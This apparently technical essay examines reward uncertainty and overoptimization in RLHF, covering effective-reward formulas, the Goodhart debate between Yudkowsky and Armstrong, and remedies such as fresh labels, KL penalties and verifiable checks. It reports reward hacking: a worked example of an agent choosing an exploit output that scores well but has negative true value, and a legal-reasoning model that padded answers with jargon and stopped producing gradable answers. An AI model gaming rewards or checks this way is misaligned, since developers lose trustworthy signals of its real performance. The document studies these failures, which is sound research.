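Taking uncertainty into account doesn't always make a policy cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each score with a probability distribution over the reward r and ask which single number should enter the formula for the optimal policy. One answer comes from treating RLHF as Bayesian inference, where a response with reward r gets the weight e^(ηr). Averaging this weight over the uncertain r gives the effective reward

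(1/η)·ln E[e^(ηr)], which for a normal distribution equals μ + ησ²/2.

Uncertainty raises the score because the exponential function curves upwards. Suppose response A is known to have a reward of 0.5, while response B has an estimated reward of 0.3 with σ = 0.3. At η = 10, B's effective reward is 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the policy prefers B. Like GP-UCB's bonus, the added 0.45 favors uncertain options. This would be useful if raters were about to judge B, but they aren't.

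The bonus depends on whether the agent averages the reward or the weights e^(ηr). The penalized objective J(π) is linear in the reward, so a policy that maximizes the expected value of J(π) uses only μ and prefers A. Averaging the weights instead puts heavy emphasis on the chance that B is excellent.

To protect against errors in the learned reward, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can change the distribution of the reward r but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. The effective reward becomes −(1/η)·ln E[e^(−ηr)], which equals μ − ησ²/2 when r is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The three rules of Coste and colleagues are special cases or approximations of this formula. The mean is the limit as η approaches zero, the minimum is the limit as η approaches infinity, and the variance penalty is exact for normal distributions when its coefficient is η/2.

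The approximation fails when the distribution is far from normal and η is large. If eight of ten members give a response a reward of 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.16. At η = 50, the exact formula gives 0.03, while the variance penalty gives −3.2, far below any member's score. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues derive these rules without testing them on a policy, and they note that none of the rules can help unless the variance tracks real uncertainty.

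### Whether a Bayesian agent escapes Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, as Gao and colleagues quote it, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that a powerful optimizer seeks out the places where its proxy overestimates the true value, and that uncertainty about the right values does not help if the agent's model of that uncertainty also contains errors. Stuart Armstrong is more hopeful, arguing in *All I Know Is Goodhart* (2019) and related posts that an agent can reduce the effect, or even remove it, by including everything it knows about its own uncertainty when it calculates expected utility.

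Armstrong's claim holds mathematically if the agent's prior is correct, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's remedy removes disappointment. When the reward model is the posterior mean, the average true reward equals the average score under every policy, whatever its KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proof.

The disagreement is about how likely an agent is to have a correct prior. Suppose an agent believes that every output has a 1% chance of being an exploit, which looks good but has a value of −10. That rate is accurate across the reference policy's outputs, but half of the outputs with a score of 2 are exploits. The agent values an output with that score at 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88 and prefers it to a safe output worth 1, even though its true expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.

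A better Bayesian agent would assign a higher probability of an exploit to higher-scoring outputs, and would choose the safe output. This requires a model of how its reward model fails on outputs that nobody has labelled. Armstrong's argument is sound for an agent with such a model, but Yudkowsky's better fits today's developers, who have only a few rough estimates of σ and no way to check them at the outputs the search will select. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes fails catastrophically with high probability.

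### Fresh labels, strong penalties and checkable rewards

New labels on the current policy's outputs address the broken assumption most directly. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, the true reward is

R = d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

This is k times the gain from a single stage of length d/k, so four stages would allow four times the peak gain. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula must fail at some k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but the gains diminish with each iteration.

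In Ye and Benton's experiments, the results depended heavily on how the reward model learned from the expert's labels. Putting the expert's feedback in the reward model's prompt achieved about 35% of the possible improvement, almost all of it from the first update. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's full written judgements achieved all of the possible improvement, with a third as many expert labels as direct training for Qwen and a tenth as many for Haiku. When the reward model learned only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps of every update, even with the same number of labels.

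In the prompt-based runs, choosing the outputs where the grader's repeated scores varied most for feedback worked no better than choosing outputs at random, so this measure of uncertainty apparently did not identify worthwhile queries. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model. They also found that a policy is hard to repair once it has overoptimized, so late labels may be less useful than early ones.

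A strong KL penalty keeps the policy among outputs that resemble the labelled ones, which limits both the errors it can exploit and the improvement it can make. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the true reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a check, such as a known answer or unit tests. The check then scores every output the policy writes, as GP-UCB requires. The regret theorems still do not cover PPO or similar training on a neural network, but overestimates are now tested. An output can still pass the check without doing the task well, and more checking cannot fix this. Tasks such as writing fiction or planning research have no such check, which is why Ye and Benton needed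 an expert.

A policy can also stop producing outputs that the check can evaluate. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning with 84 test questions, describes a model whose accuracy fell during training while its outputs became longer and included more citations and jargon. The share of outputs in the required answer format dropped by 79 percentage points because the model filled its length limit with text and gave no final answer. This drop accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. On the few questions the model still answered in that format, its accuracy was about 10 points higher than before.
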